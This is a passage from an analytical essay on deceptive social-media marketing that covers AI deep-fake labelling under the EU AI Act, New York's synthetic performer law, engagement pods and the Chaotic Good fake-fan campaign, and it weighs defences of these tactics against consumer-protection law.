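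Under the Act, a deep fake is an AI-made or AI-altered picture, recording or video that closely resembles "existing" people, things, places or events and that somebody would mistake for genuine. Read literally, this definition seems to leave out an invented customer, who resembles nobody in particular. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend it to people who "can plausibly exist", on the ground that such content can deceive just as well. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read "existing" more narrowly. Until it does, a seller who leaves a realistic invented shopper unlabeled takes a considerable risk.

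The duty to label falls on the "deployer", the business that decides whether and how to use the AI system. A company that hires an advertising agency and lets it make those decisions is not the deployer. Viewers must be able to notice the label when they first see the content, without any special tool. The duty applies even if the business did not mean to deceive them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The law firm Reed Smith warns that a missing label could also be a misleading omission under EU consumer law.

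Article 50 also covers AI systems that interact with people directly. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers must design AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. A marketing agent that chats with shoppers would therefore have to tell them that it is an AI and who its sponsor is.

The AI Act's labeling duties mostly don't cover written reviews. The deep-fake duty doesn't apply to text, and the separate duty for text applies only to material that informs the public on matters of public interest. Even that material is exempt if someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. An invented customer who appears only in writing may therefore need no visible label, although the review would still break the consumer-law ban on false reviews.

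New York's law on synthetic performers took effect on June 9, 2026. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a business that creates an advertisement for its goods or services must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer it actually knows is in it. The law defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset meant to look like a human performer but not recognizable as any identifiable person, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026). The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, which is small for a national advertiser. When the bill passed, Fenwick's *Brands May Need To Disclose The Use of AI Performers* (2025) noted exceptions for audio-only advertisements, AI translation of a human performer, and advertisements for expressive works.

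Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that the duty applies whenever a synthetic performer appears, whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone. The bill's sponsors thought that unlabeled performers make it harder for people to tell fact from fiction, according to a passage quoted by the law firm MSK. The law is simple to follow because advertisers don't have to guess what viewers will believe, but it also covers harmless uses, such as a synthetic passer-by in the background of a car commercial.

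### Six personas

Persona-based posting ranges from the plainly harmless to outright fraud, and the reason for the verdict changes along the way.

The Commission's guidelines give the example of an AI-generated video for a cheese maker's campaign, in which mice serve as brand mascots and argue about the best type of cheese. The video is not a deep fake. Nobody thinks the mice are real, so nobody treats their preferences as evidence about the cheese.

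A woman who has hiked for twenty years reviews boots under the pen name "Clara Moss". Readers falsely believe that this is her name. But the review is honest, since a real person wore the boots and the name gives readers no extra reason to trust her. Calling herself "Dr. Clara Moss, podiatrist" would be deceptive if she had no medical training.

A ghostwritten founder account uses the founder's real name and face, but someone else chooses the words. The posts are honest if the founder approves them and they are true of her. If the ghostwriter invents a story about her learning the recipe from her grandmother, her real name makes the false story more believable. Private replies need more care than posts, because a customer who gets a warm personal answer thinks she has had the founder's attention. The EU is stricter about video. The Commission counts a realistic avatar of a chief executive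 congratulating employees as a deep fake, even though the executive might agree with every word.

A labeled virtual influencer isn't a real person, and viewers can learn this from the label. The character can announce a sale or model a coat, provided that the picture doesn't make the coat look better than it is. She shouldn't claim that a cream cleared up her skin, because she never used it, and some viewers who have read the label will still assume that it worked for somebody. It's unclear whether a prominent label would keep such a claim from violating section 465.2, so a careful seller would avoid having the character claim first-hand experience.

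An unlabeled AI "customer" is deceptive even if the script is accurate, because viewers take the character for a real buyer. Suppose a marketer reads 200 genuine reviews and writes a typical one for an invented woman to deliver. Everything she reports did happen to someone, but viewers will count her as one more customer, and nobody can ask her how the product held up. An open summary of the 200 reviews would have given viewers the same information without the false impression.

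Using a real person's name and photograph in a fake endorsement makes the lie more convincing, because a suspicious shopper who looks her up will find a real person. A search for an invented endorser may find nothing. The person copied is also a victim, since she may have to answer for a product she has never seen. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) describes a complaint to the FTC alleging that advertisements for Replika, a chatbot app, attached real people's social media handles to testimonials from users who did not exist. An "AI-generated" label would not fix this, because the person copied never agreed to it. Her consent would fix it, as long as the endorsement is labeled and reflects what she actually thinks. New York's law on synthetic performers doesn't help her, since it covers only performers who can't be identified as a real person.

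### The case for pseudonyms

The obvious objection is that people often have good reasons to hide who they are. A patient may want to review an antidepressant without her employer finding out. A tenant may want to warn others about a landlord who can still evict him. A woman whose violent ex-husband is looking for her may not want her name on anything. Some of the most useful reviews exist only because the writer could stay anonymous. If presenting a false identity is always deceptive, all of these people seem to be deceivers.

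But the Consumer Review Rule doesn't require legal names. Its test is whether the reviewer exists and used the product, and its definition of fake social media influence refers to accounts "not associated with a real individual". The patient's account passes this test, which TruHeight's bots would all fail.

The objection does weaken the view's claim about accountability, since readers can't hold "Clara Moss" responsible as they could a neighbor. Reputation and verification can partly make up for this. A reviewer with ten years of careful reviews on one account has a reputation to protect, and a shop can confirm that a reviewer bought the boots without publishing her name. A new account with one glowing review offers neither. Still, most people would rather read a review by an honest patient who can't be traced than one by a traceable employee who has never taken the drug, which suggests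 that experience matters more than accountability.

A good reason to hide one's name doesn't justify a seller posing as a customer. If the founder of a bag company has a stalker, she can keep her name off the internet by posting as the company. The EU bans sellers from falsely claiming to be consumers, so she would break the ban by posing as a customer even if she used her real name.

Pseudonyms can also mislead in a way that this view doesn't capture well. Suppose Clara Moss likes her boots and reviews them under five pen names, each time describing a different hike she really took. A real person runs every account and every experience is genuine, but readers will think five people liked the boots.

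## The view that faked popularity is what deceives

Like Clara Moss with her five pen names, sellers can make support look larger than it is, and they can do so without publishing any praise. LatestLY's *Fake TikTok Fans and the History 'unethical' Pop Marketing* reports that record companies in the 1990s sometimes bribed shop staff to scan CD barcodes repeatedly outside opening hours. The charts no longer showed what people were buying, even though nobody had endorsed the record or invented a fan.

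People use numbers like these as evidence. Suppose again that half of all backpacks are good, and that an ordinary buyer praises 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. One favorable comment raises the chance that a bag is good from 50% to 60%. Five favorable comments from people who made up their own minds raise it to about 88%. But if four of the five would have repeated whatever the first one wrote, the chance is still 60%, the same as after one comment. A reader who assumes the comments are independent will be far too confident, even if all five people exist and none was paid.

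In its strongest form, the view holds that coordination can mislead people even when everyone involved is sincere. Suppose a singer has 50 fans who all love her new song and agree to post about it on Friday night. If about one listener in a hundred normally posts about a song, a stranger who sees 50 posts that evening will guess that 5,000 people are listening to it, when only 50 are.

Ranking systems can also treat faked popularity as real. This deceives the users who find the song near the top of their feed and assume that listeners put it there. The program itself has no beliefs, so strictly speaking it can't be deceived.

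### How pods work

An engagement pod supplies comments right after a post appears, when they are most valuable. Platforms don't publish their ranking formulas, but made-up numbers show why timing could matter. Suppose a platform shows each new post to 100 people, and to another 1,000 if it gets at least eight responses. A post that interests 5% of viewers gets five responses and goes no further. If five pod members also comment straight away, the post has ten responses, so the platform shows it to 1,000 more people, and about 50 of them respond. The post ends up with 60 responses instead of five, and an advertiser who checked them would find that 55 were genuine.

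In *The Pod People*, Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues (2020) made what they believed was the first quantitative study of pods. They collected 1.8 million Instagram posts that users had submitted to 432 pods on Telegram. The pods had a mean of 918 members but a median of 156, because a few were very large. Members submitted their posts quickly, a median of one minute after publishing them.

The researchers trained software to tell pod posts from other posts with similar levels of engagement. Generic encouragement such as "great", "nice" and "love" was one of the clearest signs of a pod. For pods that traded comments as well as likes, the software rated a random pod post as more suspicious than a random ordinary post 94% of the time.

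They then took 800 pod users and kept the 517 with enough posts to compare. For each user, they counted comments before and after the first pod post, using only posts that the software judged had not gone through a pod. These comments at least doubled for 70% of users, and the users in this group saw a five-fold increase on average.

This was not an experiment, and people who join a pod may also start taking better photographs or posting more often. The software also missed 13% of pod posts in one test, and any it missed would make the later period look better than it was, because the earlier period had no pod posts by definition. The figures describe Instagram before 2020, and its ranking system has probably changed since. They are reasonable evidence that pods were worth joining then, but not of how much a pod would help today.

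Not everyone joins a pod to make money. Asanoska (2026) surveyed ten Instagram users who took part in pods and found that some joined out of curiosity or vanity, or for social support and collaboration. Ten people are too few to show how common these motives are. On this view, such motives wouldn't excuse the pod, because a member who joined to make friends has still promised to comment on posts before seeing them.

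### Pods that might do some good

A stronger defense is that some pods benefit the public, as the economic model in Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar implies. The model places topics around a circle and measures the distance between two influencers' topics as an angle, Δ. When one influencer comments on the other's post, her followers see the post too. For angles up to 90°, they gain cos Δ from its content and lose sin Δ in attention, so they benefit when the angle is below 45°.

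The influencer keeps only a share, γ, of the benefit, because the rest goes to the person whose post she promoted. But she bears the full loss from annoying her followers. Without a pod, she therefore comments only if γ cos Δ is at least sin Δ, which means tan Δ is at most γ. If she keeps half the benefit, she comments only on posts up to about 27° away. Her followers would also enjoy posts between 27° and 45° away, but she has no reason to promote those. A pod that makes vegan cooks comment on one another's recipes could bring such posts to their followers.

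A pod that accepts any topic requires comments on topics all the way around the circle. The content then has an average value of zero to followers but still takes up their attention. In the data from the nine Telegram pods, ordinary commenters posted about the author's main topic 42% of the time, compared with 22% for commenters from unrestricted pods. In the model, such pods exist only because advertisers cannot see where engagement comes from. If advertisers could see the source, no pod would gain by requiring comments on topics more than 90° apart.

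So the most wasteful pods depend on advertisers holding a false belief, which supports the view that faked popularity is what deceives. A pod on a single topic could perhaps tell advertisers exactly what it does and still have something to sell. But if it hides this, it deceives advertisers even if followers enjoy its posts.

The platforms don't make this distinction. Meta treats pods as a violation of Instagram's policies, and in 2018 it removed ten groups with hundreds of thousands of members in total. LinkedIn's community policies have for some years told members not to agree in advance to like or re-share one another's posts, which rules out even a pod of two people. Enforcement is difficult because the likes come from real people using their own accounts. Weerasinghe and colleagues explain that methods for catching bots, such as looking for many accounts acting in lockstep, work poorly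 on pods.

### Chaotic Good and Geese

Trend simulation doesn't need the cooperation of other users, because the marketer controls the accounts. The best-known case became public because Jesse Coren and Andrew Spelman, two co-founders of the music-marketing agency Chaotic Good Projects, described it in a live interview with a Billboard reporter at the South by Southwest festival in March 2026. New York Magazine's *Your Feed Is the Product of a Stealth Marketing Campaign* reports that Coren and Spelman, whose motto was "Everything on the internet is fake," spoke breezily about manufacturing enthusiasm for musicians with sock-puppet accounts, whose operators pose as someone else.

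Songs catch on on TikTok when many people use them in their videos. According to Gizmodo's *This Is What a Music Industry ‘Plant’ Looks Like in 2026* (2026), Spelman said the agency posts enough, from enough accounts, to "simulate the idea that the song is trending or moving". Coren said a large network of employees and contractors ran the accounts. Fan pages, meme pages and sports clips carried clients' songs.

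The agency also tried to shape what people said about its clients. Spelman said, for example, that the moment a *Saturday Night Live* performance appeared online at midnight, you should post 100 times that it was the best of the year. One of the founders called this side of the business "controlling the discourse". The Fader's *How music promo learned to blend into your feed* (2026) attributes the remark to Spelman, but The Blaze's *'Everything on the internet is fake'* attributes it to Coren, who reportedly added that the first comment people see becomes their opinion even if they haven't heard the whole album. The added remark is close to an admission that the comments are meant to replace listeners' own judgment.

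Around the end of March, the singer-songwriter Eliza McLamb responded with an essay, *Fake Fans*, which objected to the agency's hundreds of fake fan accounts. *How music marketing works* quotes her asking whether making them was now "just par for the course of being a good publicist". *If Geese are a psy-op, so is everything else* (Pace-McCarrick, 2026) reports that she had also found the rock band Geese on the agency's client list, as well as Oklou and Mk.gee. The agency then removed client names from its website, but the Billboard interviewer told the newsletter Can't Get Much Higher that the agency had left them on Instagram.

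The story reached a much larger audience on April 14, when WIRED published a report headlined "The Fanfare Around the Band Geese Actually Was a Psyop" (a psychological operation, usually a military one). Geese were already successful, and the New Yorker had named their album *Getting Killed* the best of 2025. A third co-founder, Adam Tarsia, confirmed to WIRED that the agency had run a TikTok campaign for the band.

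Particle's *Geese ‘Psyop’ Story Puts Algorithmic Music Marketing Under Scrutiny* reports that the agency denied using bots or inflating stream counts and said humans ran its campaigns. But LatestLY describes an automated system running on thousands of iPhones. Coren's remark about employees and contractors fits the agency's version better, although people can also use software to post.

If the denial is true, the agency did not fake its clients' listening figures. But the denial doesn't address the complaint about the fan accounts. When three contractors write 100 posts, viewers think they are seeing 100 fans, just as they would if a script had written the posts.

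The headline probably claimed too much about the band. Pixel Envy's *The Wild Geese Chase* notes that McLamb said she did not consider Geese a psyop, and Garbage Day's *The Geese Psyop Is A Psyop* suggests the agency may have exaggerated its powers. In *Geese on Psyop Claims*, Graves (2026) thought WIRED had described a conventional modern marketing budget. He also quotes the band's replies to Rolling Stone in September. The bassist, Dominic DiGesu, invited doubters to come to a show and count the bots. The singer, Cameron Winter, said the band had learned to attend Zoom meetings about how its record would be advertised, which suggests the musicians hadn't followed the details.

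Joe Lim claims to have worked on a much larger scale. According to The Blaze, he told New York Magazine that his company, Floodify, controlled 65,000 dummy accounts at its peak and promoted music for all the major labels. Someone who sells fake popularity has a reason to inflate his numbers. Lim also said he closed the company after he accidentally posted one video from 7,000 accounts and all of them were banned. If so, the platforms may have noticed the repetition rather than the deception, and a more careful operator might have lasted longer.

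### Trend simulation under endorsement law

The law firm AGG's *A ‘Psy Op’ in Indie Rock* concludes that undisclosed fake-fan marketing is "not a close call" under FTC guidance. If the agency ran fan-style accounts as part of a paid campaign, the posts needed a clear disclosure. The artist, the label and the agency can all be responsible, and a band that benefits from a campaign may not escape liability by saying it didn't know the details.

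The firm also sees risks under state consumer protection laws and the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue competitors over false advertising. A rival artist could argue that fake popularity diverted sales by misleading listeners and playlist curators and skewing recommendation algorithms. AGG admits that this would be a fairly novel use of the Act. The rival would also have to show harm to their own sales or reputation, which seems difficult when thousands of artists compete for the same listeners.

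AGG's conclusion is a law firm's opinion, not a ruling, and it is more convincing for some posts than for others. A contractor who poses as a fan and writes "best performance of the year" is clearly endorsing the performance. A basketball clip with a client's song in the background is harder to classify, because it doesn't praise the song and viewers may not think about who chose the music. But 500 such clips can persuade people that the song is popular. Endorsement law applies to what each message conveys, so it can miss a false impression created by many posts together.

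### Fake indicators and real people

Section 465.8 of the US Consumer Review Rule, *Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), forbids anyone to sell or distribute fake indicators of social media influence, or to "purchase or procure" them. The person must have known, or had reason to know, that the indicators were fake. For a buyer to break the rule, the indicators must also materially misrepresent the buyer's influence or importance for a commercial purpose. A seller can break it if customers could use the indicators that way, even if none do.

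The rule mainly targets a large trade in bought popularity metrics. *DarkGram* (2024), a study of cybercriminal channels on Telegram, counted 4,051 websites that offered to boost engagement on 51 platforms. The FTC brought its first complaint about such sales in 2019, against the company Devumi (Smith and Gordon, *Website and Its Operator Settle FTC Charges They Sold Fake Indicators*, 2019). BCLP's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators* gives the example of someone who buys views to make a post look more popular than it is.

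Indicators of influence are any metrics that the public uses to judge how influential someone is, including followers, views, likes, shares and comments. A consumer group asked to add hidden engagement metrics that bring an algorithmic advantage, but the FTC (2024) declined when it published the final rule. Section 465.8 therefore does not cover a marketer who feeds a ranking system false signals that no user can see, even though users see the results in their feeds.

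It is less clear whether the Rule covers a pod. Members trade likes rather than buy them, but a like obtained by trade has surely been "procured". However, the like must also be "fake", a word the Rule applies to indicators generated by bots, by accounts "not associated with a real individual", by accounts that use a person's information without consent, and by hijacked accounts. Pod members are real people using their own accounts, so their likes fit none of these categories.

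The definition also has a catch-all for indicators that otherwise do not reflect a real person's or entity's "activities, opinions, findings, or experiences". When a pod member likes a post that bores her, she isn't expressing an opinion, but pressing the button is arguably an activity, and the word "or" suggests that this is enough. The FTC could reply that this reading would also protect someone who likes whatever strangers pay her to like, which is hardly the rule's purpose. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar think that pods go against the spirit of the rule but don't directly fall under it, and they want regulators to ban trading engagement for engagement. Their reading of the current text seems the better one, though a pod could still violate section 5 of the FTC Act.

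The rule fits Chaotic Good's fan accounts better. If a contractor comments as a teenage fan who doesn't exist, the comment arguably comes from an account not associated with a real individual. Advertising agencies can also be liable under the section, according to the FTC staff's answers. But when ordinary TikTok users watch the agency's videos, their views are genuine, even if the agency's other accounts helped show them the videos.

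The EU's more broadly worded ban on false consumer reviews also covers false endorsements, and forbids traders to misrepresent "social endorsements" to promote products. The amending directive that added this ban gives social media likes as an example of an endorsement. It also describes transferring a user's like from one piece of content to another, so that she seems to approve of something she never endorsed. The user and her original like are real, but the trader has misrepresented her opinion.

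An influencer who sells promotion is probably a trader, and a like she gives because her engagement pod's rules require it is arguably a false endorsement. But the ban on false endorsements doesn't define "false", so she could argue that a real person's like is never false.

### Ten friends, an email and a network of fan pages

Most people who launch something ask for support, so a rule against all coordination would prohibit a lot of harmless behavior. Suppose a potter opens an online shop and asks ten friends to comment on her first post. Nobody is misled if they write "Congratulations!", but if they write "Best mugs I've ever owned" without having held one, they are posing as customers.

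The number of friends who comment matters less than their share of the comments. Ten comments among 400 hardly change a reader's impression, but when a post has only twelve comments, those ten are nearly all the evidence a reader has. Early comments also have more influence. On the invented platform described earlier, five were enough for the platform to show the post to another 1,000 people.

Ten friends can also turn into a pod. Digiday's *WTF is an Insta pod* describes self-organized groups of just 10 to 15 people who send one another each new post by private message. When the potter asks for a favor, a friend who dislikes the mugs can keep quiet. But once the friends agree to comment on everything any of them posts, they have to comment even on posts they dislike, so their comments no longer show what they like.

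Now suppose the potter emails all 2,000 of her past customers on launch day and invites them to say what they think of her new range. Sixty comment. Most wouldn't have done so that day without the email, so the post looks livelier than it otherwise would. But each customer knows the pottery and is free to criticize it or ignore the email. The Consumer Review Rule exempts general invitations of this kind, which suggests that the FTC regards them as normal.

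Small changes can make the email misleading. If the potter sends it only to customers who gave five stars last time, the comments will be more favorable than her customers' opinions overall. FTC staff say that the Rule doesn't specifically prohibit asking only customers who seem happy, but that doing so could violate the FTC Act. If she supplies the wording, 60 people will repeat one person's opinion. If she asks customers to comment within the first hour "so the algorithm picks us up", they may be sincere, but she is using them to make a ranking system overestimate interest in her mugs.

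With a paid network of fan pages, the potter can look popular even if nobody likes her work. Three contractors post whatever she pays for from 100 accounts, so readers think 100 people chose to talk about the mugs when only the potter did.

The email mainly changes who speaks up and when. The pod requires its members to comment whether or not they like the post, and the fan pages add speakers who don't exist. An organizer can tell these cases apart by asking what a participant who hated the mugs would do. The friend would say nothing and the customer might complain, but the pod member and the contractor would praise the mugs anyway.

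The singer's 50 fans would pass this test, since any of them could have stayed silent, but a stranger would still overestimate her audience a hundredfold. The strongest version of the view counts this as deception. That seems too strict, because most people know that fans get together to support artists, and a stranger can allow for it. It would be different if the singer's manager had organized the evening and told the fans not to mention it.

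## The view that these tactics are ordinary marketing

Defenders of growth tactics think people take marketing into account, much as they do with fans who organize to support an artist. Adults know that companies pay for much of what appears online, so they discount it, try the product and keep it only if they like it. On this view, a fake fan account is no more dishonest than a poster or a salesman who pesters radio stations to play a record.

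This view appeared several times in the argument over Geese, a rock band that Chaotic Good promoted on TikTok. Paste's *Congratulations, you discovered digital marketing* described the supposed psyop as a marketing budget from a reputable independent label. Its writer, Grace Robins-Somerville, doesn't mind musicians using such services "so long as the music itself is good". She would rather have a label pay someone to praise a television performance from 12 burner accounts, which hide who runs them, than have the singer post about himself every day.

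Chaotic Good's founders made a similar case to Billboard journalist Kristin Robinson. She told Dalla Riva (2026) for *On and Off the Record* that they said they were helping artists succeed in a crowded landscape, and that they believe their mission is a good one. An unknown band can't just wait for people to look it up. The Fader cites MIDiA research in which 43% of consumers said they don't search for music on social media because the algorithm finds it for them. According to The Gray Market's *Art world, meet the new era of pay-to-play*, faked interest puts a song in front of real people, who then spread it because they like it.

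Some published defenses of Geese defend the band but not the tactic. Garbage Day argues that the band had a traditional career, with coverage in Rolling Stone and The New York Times as early as 2021, but calls hiring the agency "hilariously lame". Singer Cameron Winter says the campaign only reposted live clips and involved no comments or fake fans, which suggests he would have minded either. MusicRadar's *It was low-effort TikTok posts that were used to boost the algorithm* reports that he was relying on assurances from Chaotic Good.

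People who defend the tactic tend to conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that nobody is fooled, that nobody is harmed, and that everyone does it.

### Is anyone fooled?

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) provides the best academic support for thinking that audiences can look after themselves. It argues that people respond to a sales pitch using what they know about the product, the seller, and persuasion itself. Over a lifetime, people learn which tactics sellers use and why, and this helps them decide how to react. Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket suits him. Once he realizes that she earns commission, he hears the compliment as a sales technique. Friestad and Wright call this shift a "change of meaning".

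But the meaning changes only if the customer recognizes the tactic. The model is therefore a much better defense of labeled advertisements than of fake fans. A shopkeeper who accepts a forged banknote has been fooled, even though everyone knows that forgeries exist. People also have to learn about each new tactic, so children and newcomers to a platform are less able to protect themselves.

Marketers who run fan accounts work hard to avoid being recognized. Paste interviewed one under the name Sophia, who said, "If the copywriting sounds like promo, you've failed at the job." She studies how fans write, and to promote a singer's new merchandise she would post something like "omg i neeeeeed that crewneck" rather than an announcement with a link. She also pointed out a mistake by a supposed fan account for the singer Sombr, which kept posting behind-the-scenes footage that only his team could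 have had.

Bobby Davin, an executive at the music distributor Stem, described similar work on KQED's *Why Do Certain Songs and Bands Go Viral?*. Agencies spend months building up fan pages with unrelated content before using them for a client. Davin called the practice "incredibly common" but thought that much of modern music marketing would probably surprise casual listeners. His opinion carries some weight because Stem runs such pages itself, on a smaller scale. The months agencies spend disguising the pages also suggest that listeners don't already see through them.

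Even people close to the music business can't always tell real fans from fake ones. KQED host Alexis Madrigal first came across Geese in a video of a tattooed father explaining the band to his wife, and later learned that the video might have been part of the campaign. Winter, partly joking, told Rolling Stone that when the story broke, the band itself thought fake fans were a reasonable explanation for its success. If musicians can't be sure who their fans are, a teenager scrolling through TikTok has little chance of telling which ones are real.

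Robins-Somerville suggests that such agencies succeed because people don't want to know when someone is marketing to them. Some listeners may prefer not to know, just as people at a magic show may prefer not to know how a trick works. But people at a magic show have chosen to be fooled, whereas some Geese fans felt betrayed when they learned about the campaign. Other fans didn't mind, including a columnist at the Daily Trojan (2026), a student newspaper, who "didn't really care". That reaction is reasonable, but one fan can't waive the objection for the rest, and the FTC's test is only whether a practice would mislead a significant minority.

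### The bluffing argument

In *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, Carr (1968) gives a different reason to think business deception is innocent, comparing business to poker. A player who bets heavily on a weak hand hasn't wronged anyone, because the others expect bluffs and make their own. Carr thinks people in business likewise expect one another to exaggerate and conceal, so it would be a mistake to judge them by the standards of private life.

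This works fairly well for haggling. A trader says he can't take less than $50 for a rug, the buyer says she can't pay more than $40, and neither believes the other. In *Second Thoughts about Bluffing* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Carson argues that negotiators may misstate their positions if they have good reason to think the other side is doing the same. He also thinks that a false statement is a lie only if the speaker warrants that it is true, which roughly means assuring the listener that she can rely on it. Experienced hagglers give each other no such assurance about their lowest and highest prices.

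A customer review assures readers that what it says is true. "I carried this backpack to work for three weeks" is useful to a reader only because somebody is vouching for it. The reader also isn't bluffing the seller in return, and may not know that any bluffing is going on. A convention can excuse a marketer's exaggeration to people who know the convention, but fan accounts also reach people who may not.

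Carr also rules out some kinds of deception in poker. He calls a player who hides an ace up his sleeve a crook, and considers it unethical to play "in cahoots with someone else at the table". Three contractors who post as 100 fans are much more like players in cahoots than like one player bluffing with a weak hand. And Carr tells companies to stay within the law, which now bans invented reviewers. His argument therefore wouldn't excuse TruHeight's fake parents.

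### Is anyone harmed?

Music is probably the best case for the claim that deception does no harm. A listener can try a song for free in three minutes and skip it if she doesn't like it. MusicRadar's *People are rejecting the algorithm. They want to think and feel* points out that nobody can force people to keep listening to a band or go to its shows. An influencer called Bogie told NPR for *Was your favorite music influencer paid to post that song?* (2026) that she promotes only songs she enjoys and would post about anyway. If her followers enjoy them too, it's hard to say what they have lost.

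Few products are as easy to test as music. A parent who bought TruHeight's gummies would have to wait months for a result, and even then couldn't know how much the child would have grown without them. Even in music, attention doesn't always reflect enjoyment. Glenn McDonald, who used to analyze listening data at Spotify, told KQED that a song attached to a popular TikTok meme can become popular without anyone caring about it as music.

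Another problem with the idea that a good product deserves attention is that sellers judge their own products, and nearly all of them think their product is good. Robinson offers a more objective test, telling Dalla Riva that these campaigns work only if the music is good and that many promoted songs fail because they aren't. But if a song's failure is the evidence that it was bad, no result could count against this theory. It also doesn't account for equally good songs that nobody paid to promote.

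Those songs matter because space in a feed is limited. Suppose 100 equally good songs compete for ten places, so that each has a 10% chance. If ten labels buy a push that works, their songs take all ten places and the other 90 get nothing. If all 100 songs get such a push, each is back to a 10% chance, but every label has paid. A first push therefore helps a newcomer only while other newcomers don't get one. I'm Your Lucky Break's *why is everything a scam?* calls the news about Chaotic Good catastrophic because social media had seemed the last place where independent artists could build careers on their own. Eliza McLamb, whose essay started the controversy, called the agency's power to engineer success "unfair", according to Dazed.

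An openly paid advertisement would also take places in the feed from rival bands, so the loss of those places doesn't by itself show that fake fans are deceptive. However, listeners wouldn't take a labeled advertisement as evidence of what other listeners like. Fake fans also make a displaced band look less popular than a competitor that may have no more real fans.

Attas (1999) gives a more general reply in *What's Wrong with "Deceptive" Advertising?* He accepts that a deceptive advertisement need not harm the consumer who believes it, but asks how permitting the practice would affect society. In music, genuine fans would bear some of the harm, as honest reviewers do when others hide their sponsors. The Fader already describes something like this, with marketing so hard to spot that listeners wonder whether a label or manager is behind every positive post.

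A simpler reason to doubt the harm, raised in Garbage Day, is that nobody has shown that the Geese campaign worked. Its writer, Ryan Broderick, complains that WIRED never asked Chaotic Good for proof, and notes that some videos from accounts apparently linked to the agency had only a few hundred views. Robinson also told Levin (2026), in an interview for *Chaotic Good, Explained*, that such campaigns usually don't work. If they are right, fans and rivals have probably lost less than the headlines suggested, but it is also harder to argue that new artists need these campaigns. Even when a video gets only a few hundred views, those viewers can still be misled about who made it.

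### Does everyone do it?

Several people in the industry say the practice is normal. Robinson told Dalla Riva that every label runs such campaigns. Sophia alleges that Atlantic Records' publicity team runs at least 30 accounts for the singer Alex Warren. A marketer at a major label, cited by Tubefilter, believes that 75% of popular songs on TikTok began with a campaign that paid creators to use them.

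The 75% figure is one person's impression, and it concerns paid creators, whom a label can hire openly, so it is weak evidence of how many labels invent fans. People who use a questionable tactic also have a motive to believe that their competitors use it.

A promotional tactic can be common and still deceive people. DW's *Fake TikTok fans and pop music's 'unethical' marketing* (2026) recalls the payola scandal of the late 1950s, in which American broadcasters took cash or gifts to play certain records and didn't tell their listeners. The US outlawed the practice in 1960, but in 2005 Sony BMG and Warner Music paid $10 million and $5 million to settle cases over bribes to New York DJs. Payola was common for decades, and throughout that time it misled listeners who thought a DJ had chosen a record for its quality. Chris Anokute, a manager who has worked with Rihanna and Katy Perry, says others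 in the record business "call it marketing," but he calls it cheating. He says everyone in the business has seen their company cheat, and admits that he did too.

Competition does put pressure on people. Carson's argument about negotiators is partly about self-defense, since an honest negotiator may do badly against a dishonest one. That argument doesn't extend well to a label that uses fake fans for fear of losing to rivals that use them, because Carson's negotiator deceives someone who is deceiving him, while the label would be deceiving listeners who have done nothing to it. The pressure is a better excuse for a junior employee whose boss tells her to run burner accounts than for the boss.

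A common tactic can also become honest if it is so well known that audiences expect it, as they expect film stars to be paid for commercials. Fake fans could in theory become honest this way. But Robinson says marketing stops working once people catch on to it, so labels would have little reason to pay for fake fans by the time everybody knew about them.

### What the defense gets right

The FTC said in its 1983 statement that it generally won't pursue puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. A café can advertise the best coffee in the world on its own sign because customers know who wrote it and discount the boast. Sophia's line about the crewneck would be equally harmless if the singer's official shop told fans that they neeeeed one.

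Promoting an unknown product openly is fine too. Stefania Aronin, an independent dance musician who performs as Nala, pays to advertise her own videos and told Levin that this leads to bookings. She said some of her peers had tried tactics like Chaotic Good's with weak results, which got worse after the WIRED article. Her account of her peers is secondhand and she prefers advertisements, but her own career shows that a newcomer can pay for early publicity under her own name. Sellers can also ask real customers to speak up, as the potter did when she emailed everyone who had bought her mugs.

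Paying creators to use a song is less clearly ordinary marketing. In her newsletter piece *How music marketing works*, the social media analyst Rachel Karten writes that her first reaction to the Geese story was "This is just how marketing works", but that she immediately had doubts about paying people to post a song. According to Tubefilter, the FTC says creators might not have to disclose such deals. Not disclosing seems defensible if a skater just has the song playing in the background, but not if she calls it her favorite song of the summer.

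Defenders are also right that strict rules cost small sellers a larger share of their revenue. If checking ambassadors' posts takes $5,000 of staff time a year, that is 10% of revenue for a potter who sells $50,000 worth of mugs, but only 0.001% for a company with sales of $500 million. A label may also hurt the potter's sales more, because people might look at an advertisement from a brand they know but scroll past one from a stranger.

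But allowing fake fans would hardly help her, because she can't afford 30 accounts and a team to run them. Rules that are easy to follow would help. Saying "I make these mugs" takes no effort, while monitoring dozens of ambassadors could take up her evenings, so regulators could insist on disclosure and be more forgiving about monitoring.

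## What disclosure can repair and what it cannot

When a potter praises her mugs and adds "I make these mugs", readers have what they need to judge her praise. The same words wouldn't correct the false impression if she had invented a customer or bought 400 likes. Whether disclosure can fix hidden sponsorship, false identity and faked popularity alike depends partly on whether they are one problem.

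### One wrong or three

There is a good case that hiding a seller's role and faking people or likes are the same deception. Most of the deceptive promotions described so far have a seller behind them. TruHeight's fake parents, Chaotic Good's fan pages and the reviewer with the free knife all looked independent of a company that was supplying the words, the money or the knife. On this view, people are deceived because they can't see that dependence. Invented people and bought likes are just ways of hiding it, so revealing it should end the deception.

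If that were right, a false identity or an inflated count would be harmless whenever the speaker had no tie to the seller or the tie was public. The table gives a case for each combination of the three features.

| Hidden tie to the seller | False speaker | Inflated support | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A potter announces her new mugs from her shop's account. |
| Yes | No | No | A hunter who already loves a brand of knives gets one free and praises it without mentioning the gift. |
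| No | Yes | No | In a post marked as an ad, an invented cyclist says a backpack kept her laptop dry for three weeks. |
| No | No | Yes | Twelve real founders, all unpaid, like every product that any of them launches. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A bag company's copywriter posts a single review as a nurse who doesn't exist. |
| Yes | No | Yes | A café gives 200 real customers $5 each to like its post, and nobody mentions the money. |
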